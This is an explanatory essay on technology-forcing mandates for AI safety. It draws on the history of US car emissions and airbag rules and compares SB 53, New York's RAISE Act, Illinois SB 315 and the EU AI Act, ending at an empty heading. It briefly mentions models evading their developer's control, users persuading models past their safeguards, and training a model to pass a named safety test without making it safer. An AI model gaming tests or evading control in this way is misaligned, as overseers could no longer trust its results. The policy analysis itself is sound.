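# Technology-Forcing Mandates for AI Safety: Design, Costs and Unintended Effects

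## What is a technology-forcing mandate?

A technology-forcing mandate is a legal duty to reach, by a deadline, a result that existing technology cannot deliver. The government sets the result and the deadline, and firms have to invent the means. The approach developed in environmental and product-safety law. Its best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required deep cuts in car exhaust emissions before carmakers had a way to make them. In artificial intelligence, such a mandate would require the companies that train the most capable models to reach a level of safety that their present methods do not achieve. No AI law yet imposes a full mandate of this kind, with a demanding test, a charge for failing it and public money for the research. Predictions about how such a law would turn out have to draw on older mandates in other industries, formal models and the first few years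 of narrower AI laws, some of which are better guides than others.

Scholars differ somewhat on how far beyond current technology the required result must be. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) describe a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses a weaker definition, in which the technology is not yet in wide commercial use but an experiment or pilot has already shown that it can work. A regulator who follows Gerard and Lave may therefore be betting that someone will develop a working prototype.

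### Other kinds of rule

Most regulation is less ambitious than a technology-forcing mandate. A technology-following rule legally requires only the adoption of means that already exist. The National Research Council notes that European governments long required a new vehicle-emission control device only after it had succeeded in the American market. Los Angeles County had to take much the same approach in the 1950s. When county supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold there, the county's lawyers told him that any such requirement would be void until someone had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market.

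A design standard specifies the means, as when a building code requires fire doors of a stated thickness, while a performance standard specifies the result and lets the firm choose the method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives the example of plants beside a railway. A tight performance standard could require the railway to keep them at least three feet from the track, whether by mowing, spraying or bringing in goats. A looser one could require only that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, which gives both sides more room to argue. "Be safe" is looser still, and a Mercatus Center author often heard it called the purest performance standard in the halls of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

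A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own plan for handling a risk and, in the AI versions, to publish it. For example, under rules from 1996, American meat and poultry plants must list the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor readings against it, and correct whatever went wrong when a reading exceeds it. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, but the plant chooses the limits. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify regulations by when the regulator steps in: when the firm plans (management-based rules), when it acts (design standards), or when its outputs reach the world (performance standards).

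The labels "design", "performance" and "management" describe what the law fixes, while "forcing" and "following" describe whether the means of compliance existed when the law passed. A technology-forcing mandate is therefore usually a performance standard set above what anyone can yet achieve. The three-foot rule is also a performance standard, but it forces no new technology because railways already own mowers. Coglianese and colleagues report that regulators can set the required level by asking how much risk is acceptable or by asking what known technology can achieve. A regulator who starts from known technology will rarely force anything new. Ashford, writing about the regulation of chemicals, observes that rules force technology "to different degrees", and he counts stringency and the time allowed for compliance among the features that can change the climate for innovation.

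### Three tests

A technology-forcing mandate is a rule that requires a firm to achieve a result beyond the reach of current technology and attaches a consequence to failure that the firm cannot ignore.

A requirement to "be safe" does not set a useful result, because no inspector could check it. Neither does a bare duty to have a plan, which a firm can satisfy by having one. Setting a checkable result for AI is harder than it looks. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose models badly. A car's braking system that contains AI can still take the ordinary brake test, but a language model has no single job to test, and the outputs that might worry a regulator are often too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. They prefer management-based rules, but also accept targeted requirements where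 the danger is well specified, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Their objection therefore applies mainly to a mandate for AI safety in general. A mandate aimed at one named danger can avoid the objection, but it does not address other dangers.

A law that every developer can already meet only follows technology, while one that nobody has any idea how to meet amounts to a delayed ban. A technology-forcing mandate falls somewhere between the two, and deciding where to set it takes technical judgement. The upper limit for AI was fairly clear in 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review, found that many techniques reduced risk but that existing methods could not prove a system safe. A law passed that year requiring such proof would have met Gerard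 and Lave's definition, but probably not the National Research Council's, which calls for a working pilot.

The Senate committee behind the 1970 Act wrote that existing polluters should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the line in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), when it refused to let an electric utility overturn an approved clean-air plan by arguing that compliance was impossible. Where the penalty is only money, a developer can weigh it against the cost of research. Suppose it thinks that $50 million of research has an even chance of producing a method that meets the standard. Leaving aside whatever else the method might earn, the developer does better to skip the research and pay the penalty unless missing the standard would cost more than $100 million.

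The firm also has to believe that the regulator will enforce the mandate. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a research review by the think tank ITIF, lists 12 conditions that make innovation more likely. They include credible enforcement and little prospect that higher authorities will force the regulator to relax the rules. None of the conditions, alone or combined, guarantees that firms will innovate.

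### Why a government would try it

The economic case for a mandate starts from the accident costs that fall on people other than the developer, which don't appear in the developer's accounts. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it $200 million and outsiders $5 billion. On average, the spending saves the developer $2 million and outsiders $50 million. Society would gain $42 million overall, but the developer would lose $8 million, so it doesn't spend the money. Economists call the $50 million in expected costs to outsiders an externality. Coglianese and Lazer argue more generally that private firms tend to produce too little of social goods such as worker safety or a clean environment, and Gerard and Lave treat charging firms for these outside costs as the purpose of technology forcing.

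Customers could in principle close the gap by paying for safety, but carmakers in the 1950s did not find them willing to. Arbel (2026) recalls in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no edge over its rivals. A developer that spends on safety alone may also lose time. Bores writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that when competitors skip safety steps and get to market first, everyone else comes under pressure to skip them too. Bores is a New York legislator arguing for a law, so he is not neutral, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A rule that binds every developer at once removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

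A common rule could do that without forcing any technology. The reason to force it is that a technology-following rule can reward firms for not inventing. Under the legal opinion that stopped Hahn in Los Angeles, carmakers that never perfected a device would never have to fit one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of colluding to keep clean technology off the market. The suit ended in a consent judgment. The switch to technology forcing came the following year, and course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute it to poor experience with technology-following. A fixed date changes the incentive because a firm with the invention can comply when its rivals cannot.

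### Too early or too late

Any such law faces the Collingridge dilemma, a problem of timing that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but cannot yet see what needs changing. Once the harms are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, raises a related difficulty for AI called the "pacing problem", which is that technology often moves faster than the law can.

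People draw opposite advice from this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommend forbearance, with governments applying existing law on fraud, discrimination and product safety, gathering evidence, and keeping the "option value" of waiting before they impose irreversible costs. Winter and Bullock also want to keep options open, but they think that doing so takes radical effort now if transformative AI is possible at all. The two sides disagree about whether governments that wait will still be able to act when the evidence arrives, which Collingridge doubted.

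He may have doubted it too much. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, points out that the car was thoroughly entrenched when emission rules arrived, and that engineers then rebuilt it around computers, which nobody at the time foresaw. This is encouraging for governments that act late, but it is only one industry, and Johnson adds that its players were much easier to identify than those in an emerging technology.

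Technology forcing avoids part of the dilemma because the regulator doesn't need to know how firms will reach the result, which is often what an outsider knows least about. But someone still has to choose the result and decide roughly how long it should take, and early in a technology's life both choices are guesses.

### Compute, tests and the supply chain

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers repeatedly until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do 10^26 of them (a one followed by 26 zeros). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It is attractive because a developer can estimate training compute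 before training begins, long before anyone can test the finished model. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and how well it indicates danger changes over time. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes how a compute threshold and a money threshold that start out covering the same models come to cover different ones as hardware gets cheaper.

A safety test checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether a persistent user can persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Coglianese and colleagues contrast smokestack emissions, which a regulator can measure with a monitor, with rare catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, where the regulator has to rely on predictions. Tests for the gravest AI risks, such as catastrophic misuse, also produce predictions.

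Upstream firms build general models, and downstream firms adapt them and sell products. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide this chain into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and warn that interventions are blunter further upstream. The first recommendation in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) is to regulate uses and impact, which suggests intervening downstream.

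*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a game in which an upstream creator builds a model with some level of safety and performance, and a downstream specialist adapts it. Weak safety rules on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rules. Suitable standards on both players can raise both safety and performance, because they commit each player to its share of the work. Since this result comes from a two-player game, it shows that weak rules can backfire, but not how often they do.

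Rules on upstream firms also have gaps, because capability moves downstream. A forum post, *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, lists three routes: fine-tuning (further training on new data), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and open-weight release (publishing the model's internal numbers). The post still favours starting with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because their spending is visible enough for a regulator to enforce the rules.

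### A hypothetical mandate

A mandate that combines these parts might require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to show, by a set date, that the model passes a named safety test. A developer that missed the date would pay a surcharge, which the government would spend on subsidies for safety research.

This law sets a result, which is passing the test. Whether current technology can achieve that result depends entirely on the test and the pass mark, which a legislature might well leave to an agency. The surcharge is much milder than closure, since a developer that fails can keep selling its model as long as it pays. If the surcharge is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, the scheme is closer to a licence fee than to a mandate.

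Cost shifting occurs when a rule's cost moves from the party the law names, here the developer, to someone else. If a developer owes a $100 million surcharge and recovers $60 million of it by raising prices, its customers have paid 60 per cent of the charge, a share economists call the pass-through. Many of those customers are downstream firms, which may raise their own prices. Costs can also move without a price change. A developer might write contracts that leave the testing to downstream firms, and if those firms test less well than the developer could have, the outsiders whom the legislature set out to protect bear part of the cost.

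Goal displacement happens when the procedure or measure meant to serve a rule's purpose replaces that purpose. A railway can obey a rule to keep plants three feet from the track and still leave a dead pine at four feet that could burn or fall across the line. Coglianese and Crum give an example from AI, where a ban on racial variables will not end discrimination if the model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. Precise measures are especially open to this problem because the firm knows exactly where its duty ends, but vague ones are hard to enforce. The hypothetical mandate is vulnerable at its named test, because a developer could train its model to do well on that test without making it any safer elsewhere. A regulator who saw only the passing result could not tell the difference.

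## Did earlier mandates force the technology they asked for?

The US car industry offers the best evidence on technology forcing, because the federal government tried it there twice around 1970. The Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent, and a separate safety rule required them to protect people who had not buckled their seat belts. The emissions mandate led carmakers to fit catalytic converters to most new American cars by 1975, although they met the original limits years late. Airbags became compulsory only after nearly two decades. California tried a third mandate in 1990, for cars with no exhaust emissions, but had to scale it back.

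### A 90 per cent cut by 1975

Before 1970, under acts of 1965 and 1967, federal officials could set emissions limits only as strict as existing methods allowed. The secretary in charge testified in 1967 that the state of the art "has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted his remark in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), its ruling on the first dispute over the deadline set in 1970.

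On the last day of 1970, Congress required emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide from 1975 cars to be at least 90 per cent below the levels allowed for 1970 cars. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 per cent a year later. In June 1971 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits for 1975 cars at 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide, along with the test for measuring them. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

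That gave carmakers less than four years. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) report in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that Ford needed 44 to 60 months to make a significant design change, and that the industry complained more about cost than about impossibility. A General Motors vice-president told the Senate in 1972 that such strict limits did not appear to be warranted, even to protect health. Chrysler warned in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement in 1973 that the rules could add $1,300 to the cost of owning and driving a car. The oil company Mobil ran advertisements about "The $66 billion mistake". Chrysler was meanwhile spending only 10 to 16 per cent as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford. Some people therefore suspected it of stalling, though it was also a smaller company with less to invest.

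### The escape hatch

Congress had allowed for the possibility that the carmakers were right. A company could ask EPA to suspend the 1975 standards for one year, and EPA had 60 days to answer. The company had to show that effective technology was not available. EPA also had to find that the company had tried in good faith to meet the standards, that a delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare, and that neither a continuing National Academy of Sciences study nor other information indicated that effective technology was available.

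Five companies applied for a suspension of the limits in March and April 1972, Volvo first. EPA held two weeks of hearings and collected results from 500 test cars. Only one car had met the limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles. EPA still refused the suspension, relying on a prediction of what the cars would emit. It generally started from a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, raised the figure to allow for lead in the fuel, wear, and differences between prototypes and production cars, and lowered it to allow for one replacement of the catalyst. General Motors had mainly tested a different kind of catalyst, so EPA took readings from General Motors cars with no converter and calculated what they would emit with one from a supplier, Engelhard.

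The National Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but that the larger manufacturers might still meet the standard if they could replace catalysts, average emissions across cars and count on low-lead fuel. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, argued that wrongly granting a delay would be worse than wrongly refusing one, because EPA could relax the standard later but probably could not take back a delay that companies had relied on.

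The D.C. Circuit worried that this could put Ford at a disadvantage, because Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors and cleaner cars of that period drove worse. If the government held firm until factories had tooled up and then relaxed the standard to suit the slowest company, Ford would be left selling worse-driving cars for no reason. The court also thought a year's delay would do little environmental harm, since 1974 cars already emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a law reporter's digest of the case, records that in February 1973 the court found that the carmakers had shown the technology to be unavailable. The court sent the case back to EPA without ordering a suspension.

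EPA then set interim limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half what the law had allowed the year before. Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was nonetheless "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II promised to look for administrative, legislative and legal ways to soften both the interim and the final standards.

### The converter and the delays

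The interim limits were still strict enough that almost every carmaker turned to the catalytic converter. This canister in the exhaust system contains a catalyst that helps unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. The most effective early version used a noble metal such as platinum. Lead ruins the catalyst, so EPA also had to make low-lead fuel available. Controlling nitrogen oxides required a later device, the three-way converter, which carmakers adopted between 1979 and 1981.

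More delays followed. By March 1975 EPA was deciding whether to suspend the standards for 1977 cars, according to a *Science* article in the Congressional Record (1975). President Ford said in a statement, held in the Ford Presidential Library, that EPA's administrator considered the sulfuric acid mist from converter-equipped cars a potentially serious new health hazard. The interim limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide stayed in place through the 1979 model year. In 1977 Congress put off the original limits again and loosened the nitrogen oxides limit to 1.0 gram per mile.

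The federal limits that Chen and colleagues list show how late each target arrived:

| Pollutant | Original target (grams per mile) | Model year first due | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The carbon monoxide limit did not fully apply even in 1981, because EPA gave waivers to about a third of gasoline cars in the 1981 and 1982 model years. But the interim limits were already about 83 per cent below the emissions of an uncontrolled car, and the limits that applied in 1981 were about 95 per cent below. Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, report that average carbon monoxide levels in American air have fallen by 86 per cent over the life of the Act, though the Act also covers power stations and factories. The mandate seems to me a success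 in substance, because it removed most of the pollution despite arriving five years late.

The hearings had the useful side effect of gathering research on emission controls, which carmakers could not share under the decree that settled the 1969 antitrust case. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this restriction left no one knowing how far the technology had come, and that EPA filled the gap through its hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975. A company that wanted a delay had to hand over its test results, and EPA subpoenaed results from catalyst makers and from carmakers that had not applied for one.

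The episode does not show that a government can mandate invention. Gerard and Lave, who studied these same amendments in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), warned that "it is not possible to force invention". Hudson's *Technology-forcing policies* quotes that line from a later book, which adds that forcing can lock in an inferior technology. Congress had expected carmakers to study new kinds of engine, but they had billions of dollars invested in the piston engine and worked mostly on cleaning up its exhaust. One senator complained in the Congressional Record in 1973 that the law was compelling the industry to keep "a dirty motor" and add devices to it.

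### Airbags

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe car emissions and car safety as close to an ideal natural experiment because the same companies faced two new federal agencies at the same time. The safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its rule in 1970. Only 25 to 30 per cent of motorists wore seat belts, so the rule required "passive" protection, which worked without any action by the occupant, in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats a year later. To pass, a car had to hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour without the dummy inside showing certain injuries.

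This mandate was, on paper, at least as good as the one for emissions. It had a date and a test, and the industry had introduced airbag systems by 1973. But in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court delayed the rule. The judges accepted that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist, but objected that it had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective.

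Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that by the mid-1980s, after "devastating losses" of this kind, the agency had largely given up making rules. It was recalling defective cars instead, which courts readily allowed. When it returned to rulemaking around the turn of the century, it mostly required technologies that carmakers were already putting in many of their cars or planning to, such as electronic stability control, so the industry had little reason to sue. Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to more deaths, and they find that recalls had no demonstrable effect on overall safety.

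In their 2007 comparison, Gerard and Lave attribute the two mandates' different outcomes to politics and the way each agency carried out its mandate, and rule out differences in cost or complexity. In an earlier paper, summarised by Lee and colleagues, they point to who could grant a delay. Beyond a one-year suspension, EPA needed an act of Congress to move its dates, whereas NHTSA could move its own, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a black box, and that the first appearance of a device is a poor measure of how hard suppliers and carmakers had to work together to make it good.

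Who wrote the standard probably mattered too. EPA also lost in court, in 1973, but Congress had written the 90 per cent cut into the statute, so the judges could question only EPA's refusal to suspend it. NHTSA had written its own standard, so a court could send the standard itself back to NHTSA.

### California's zero-emission cars

California's 1990 mandate required zero-emission vehicles, in practice battery-electric cars, to make up 2 per cent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state in 1998 and 10 per cent in 2003. The state dropped the early targets in 1996, and later revisions let carmakers meet much of the remaining obligation with credits for hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. A National Academies paper treats the mandate as overreach, which California had to scale back when carmakers could not produce compliant cars at a reasonable price.

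The credits let carmakers satisfy a zero-emission rule with cars that still produced exhaust, which weakened the pressure to improve batteries. But carmakers could also trade credits, and Tesla later earned substantial revenue by selling its surplus to competitors that had fallen short. Electric cars became a mass-market product long after the first deadlines, and it is hard to say how much the mandate contributed.

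### What separated success from failure

All three mandates had a measurable result, so measurability cannot explain why one did better. It still seems to be a minimum requirement, given the trouble over the crash dummy.

The penalty had to be believable. EPA could in theory shut down the car industry, but the D.C. Circuit observed that it would "undoubtedly never" do so, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. A fine of up to $10,000 for each violating car was more believable. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of $875 to $1,350, in 2002 dollars, for the emission controls on a 1981 car, so the maximum fine was at least seven times the cost of complying, even before adjusting the fine for inflation.

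It also helped that companies outside the regulated industry stood to make money from compliance. Catalyst and reactor manufacturers ran 116 of the 500 test cars in EPA's 1972 data, and firms outside the car industry developed the core of the three-way converter. A company selling converters has much more reason to publicize a promising result than a carmaker hoping for a delay. EPA complained in 1972 that carmakers held back progress by not working closely with their suppliers. In California in the 1990s, by contrast, no supplier could offer a battery that was both good enough and cheap enough.

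The hardest part of a mandate to design is the provision for relief from it. EPA's delays worked tolerably well because the interim limits still required most carmakers to fit converters. A delay that kept the 1974 limits would have rewarded the companies that had done least. Carlson and Burtraw draw a similar lesson from the Act as a whole: an agency needs broad discretion to adapt to new information, but also deadlines and the threat of citizen lawsuits to make it act. Relief also has to come early enough to spare the leading company what the court feared would happen to Ford. ITIF advises regulators to set long-term goals that assume costs will fall, to be "patient but vigilant" in the meantime, and to encourage competition among the regulated firms.

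Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, or whether a mandate could succeed without one of them.

### Do strict rules pay for themselves?

Economists have generally expected strict environmental rules to cost firms money. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed rules can prompt enough innovation to offset the cost of complying, and sometimes more than offset it. This became known as the Porter hypothesis. Its weak version holds only that strict rules stimulate some kind of innovation, while its strong version holds that firms end up better off.

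Evidence from the car industry supports the weak version fairly well. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports that emission-control patenting surged each time the standards tightened, and earlier research by Lee and colleagues found that the emissions mandate drove innovation. However, patents in one field can rise because engineers have left another, and carmakers complained at the time that compliance work was crowding out other research.

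There is less evidence for the strong version. When the US government banned chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, manufacturers did come up with pumps and propellants that were cheaper than the ones they replaced. Johnson also credits the emission rules with computerised engines, but that gain was unplanned and a legislature could hardly have counted on it. The National Academy warned that some 1975 control systems could reduce fuel economy by up to 12 per cent, and the cost of emission controls rose until 1981 and then fell only slightly by 1994. The National Academies paper concludes that neither the optimists nor the pessimists are always right. A government considering a mandate would be safer justifying it by the harm it prevents and treating any commercial gain as a bonus.

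### Grams per mile and AI

The parties to the emissions mandate could argue about the same quantity, because a laboratory could run a car through a fixed test, collect the exhaust and weigh the pollutants. Still, much of the data that EPA received in 1972 came from other test procedures, and EPA admitted that its conversions were not precise. Some carmakers, including Volkswagen, later cheated on the test.

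There is no agreed unit for the safety of a general AI model. A mandate could set a target for something narrower, such as how often testers manage to extract instructions for a particular weapon. But cutting that rate may not reduce the danger by the same percentage, whereas cutting grams per mile does reduce pollution proportionally. Pollution adds up across cars, so if every car emits 90 per cent less per mile, the same driving produces 90 per cent less pollution. If a developer cuts the success rate of extraction attempts from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, also a 90 per cent reduction, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times still has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which may be all that person needs.

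The regulators of the 1970s also knew more about what the solution would look like. EPA based its forecast on known parts of existing converter systems, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that approach while ruling out "crystal ball" guesswork. An agency that set a deadline for general AI safety would have trouble meeting that standard, because it could not point to a partly working device and estimate how much it would improve. It might be able to do so for a single well-defined danger. It would then need to specify which attacks testers may use, how many attempts they get and what counts as a failure, with the precision that NHTSA's test dummy specifications lacked.

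## Do today's AI safety laws force better safety technology?

Today's AI safety laws mostly don't force better safety technology. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes rules for the most capable general-purpose models. All four laws require developers to plan for severe risks and report on them, but none sets a level of safety that a model must reach. They are mainly management-based rules, with a few clauses that go further. The laws are so new that their wording is better evidence than their results. Some proposals, including one from the head of a leading AI company, come closer to forcing technology, but even that one leaves the required level of safety vague.

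### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to the largest frontier developers, each of which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reducing the risk if it does, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft.

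The law covers only catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

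None of these duties limits how dangerous a model may be. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than 1 per cent of test attempts, and its next model does so in 3 per cent. The company could improve its safeguards or hold the model back. It could also raise the limit to 5 per cent if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the justification, although the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk.

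If the company instead kept the 1 per cent limit and released the model anyway, it would break the law, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is the strongest part of SB 53, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a breach of a numerical limit is much easier to prove than a breach of a promise to take "appropriate measures".

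SB 53 mostly follows existing practice. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks, but complained that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently. A technology-following rule can still help if it brings the weaker companies up to the standard of the better ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. If the law pushed the other four to do such testing, it would probably improve safety without requiring any new technology.

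The legislature softened the law before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made risk assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds that across the states, too, the most demanding proposals have failed and those that mirror industry practice have become law.

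### New York and Illinois

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that all three state laws use the same core template. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have put a limit on the models themselves, although a vague one, by barring large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

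Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), omits the ban. The legislature could instead have replaced "unreasonable risk", which is hard to define, with a named test and a pass mark. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

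What remains of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten matters, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" the same ten. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) highlights New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date still listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* in November 2026.

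One licence-like clause bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether its models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The additional requirements the Act mentions all concern reporting and publication, so it is unclear whether the office could set a level of safety on its own authority. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That is close to setting a level of safety, because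 New York would then judge whether a company's plan was good enough as well as whether it had one. However, the bill also directs the office to consider industry best practices, and standards that only matched those practices would follow technology rather than force it.

Illinois added an outside check on large developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. They must hire an independent auditor each year to examine their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first such requirement in the United States. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety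 and Transparency Standards* (2026), which also gives the same 72-hour deadline for incidents as New York's law. The Illinois act takes effect a year before the audits begin. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* lists penalties identical to New York's.

An audit of this kind could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it would be much less useful against one that follows a weak framework. The auditor's role is roughly that of a meat plant inspector, who checks temperature readings against limits the plant chose.

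### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, models capable of large-scale harm) have applied since August 2025. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate goes further than the American laws because it covers the risk itself as well as the plan for handling it. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain. CSIS notes that legislators worded all four duties broadly because the technology was new, and left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice.

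Companies that sign the code commit to using outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts. They also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property. They commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This last commitment resembles a safety standard, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

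The EU's penalties are far heavier than the states'. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act. Article 93 also lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious concerns, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. A regulator could use these powers to insist on better safeguards than a company has, but it would decide case by case, and developers would have no fixed target years in advance.

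### How the laws compare with a mandate

The four laws do poorly on the three tests for a technology-forcing mandate:

| Law | Sets a checkable level of safety? | Requires more than current technology can do? | Has a consequence a large developer cannot ignore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, each developer sets its own thresholds | No, leading developers already published frameworks | Doubtful, up to $1 million per violation |
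| New York RAISE Act | No, although an office can add reporting rules | No | Doubtful, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, auditors check compliance | No, audits are a new duty but need no invention | Doubtful, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Only in part, since developers must mitigate risks to an unstated level | Not by its terms | Yes, up to 3 per cent of turnover and possible withdrawal |

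A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, about every 26 minutes. Its maximum EU fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. In the earlier example, $50 million of research was worth doing only if missing the standard cost more than $100 million. Exceeding that amount under SB 53 would take more than 100 violations, even at the maximum penalty for each.

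A state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might expose internal documents, so breaking the law would hurt a developer more than the fine alone would. But a developer can avoid all of this by writing a modest framework and sticking to it. Higher fines would make companies keep their promises more carefully, but wouldn't make them promise anything they don't yet know how to do.

### Voluntary commitments and Congress

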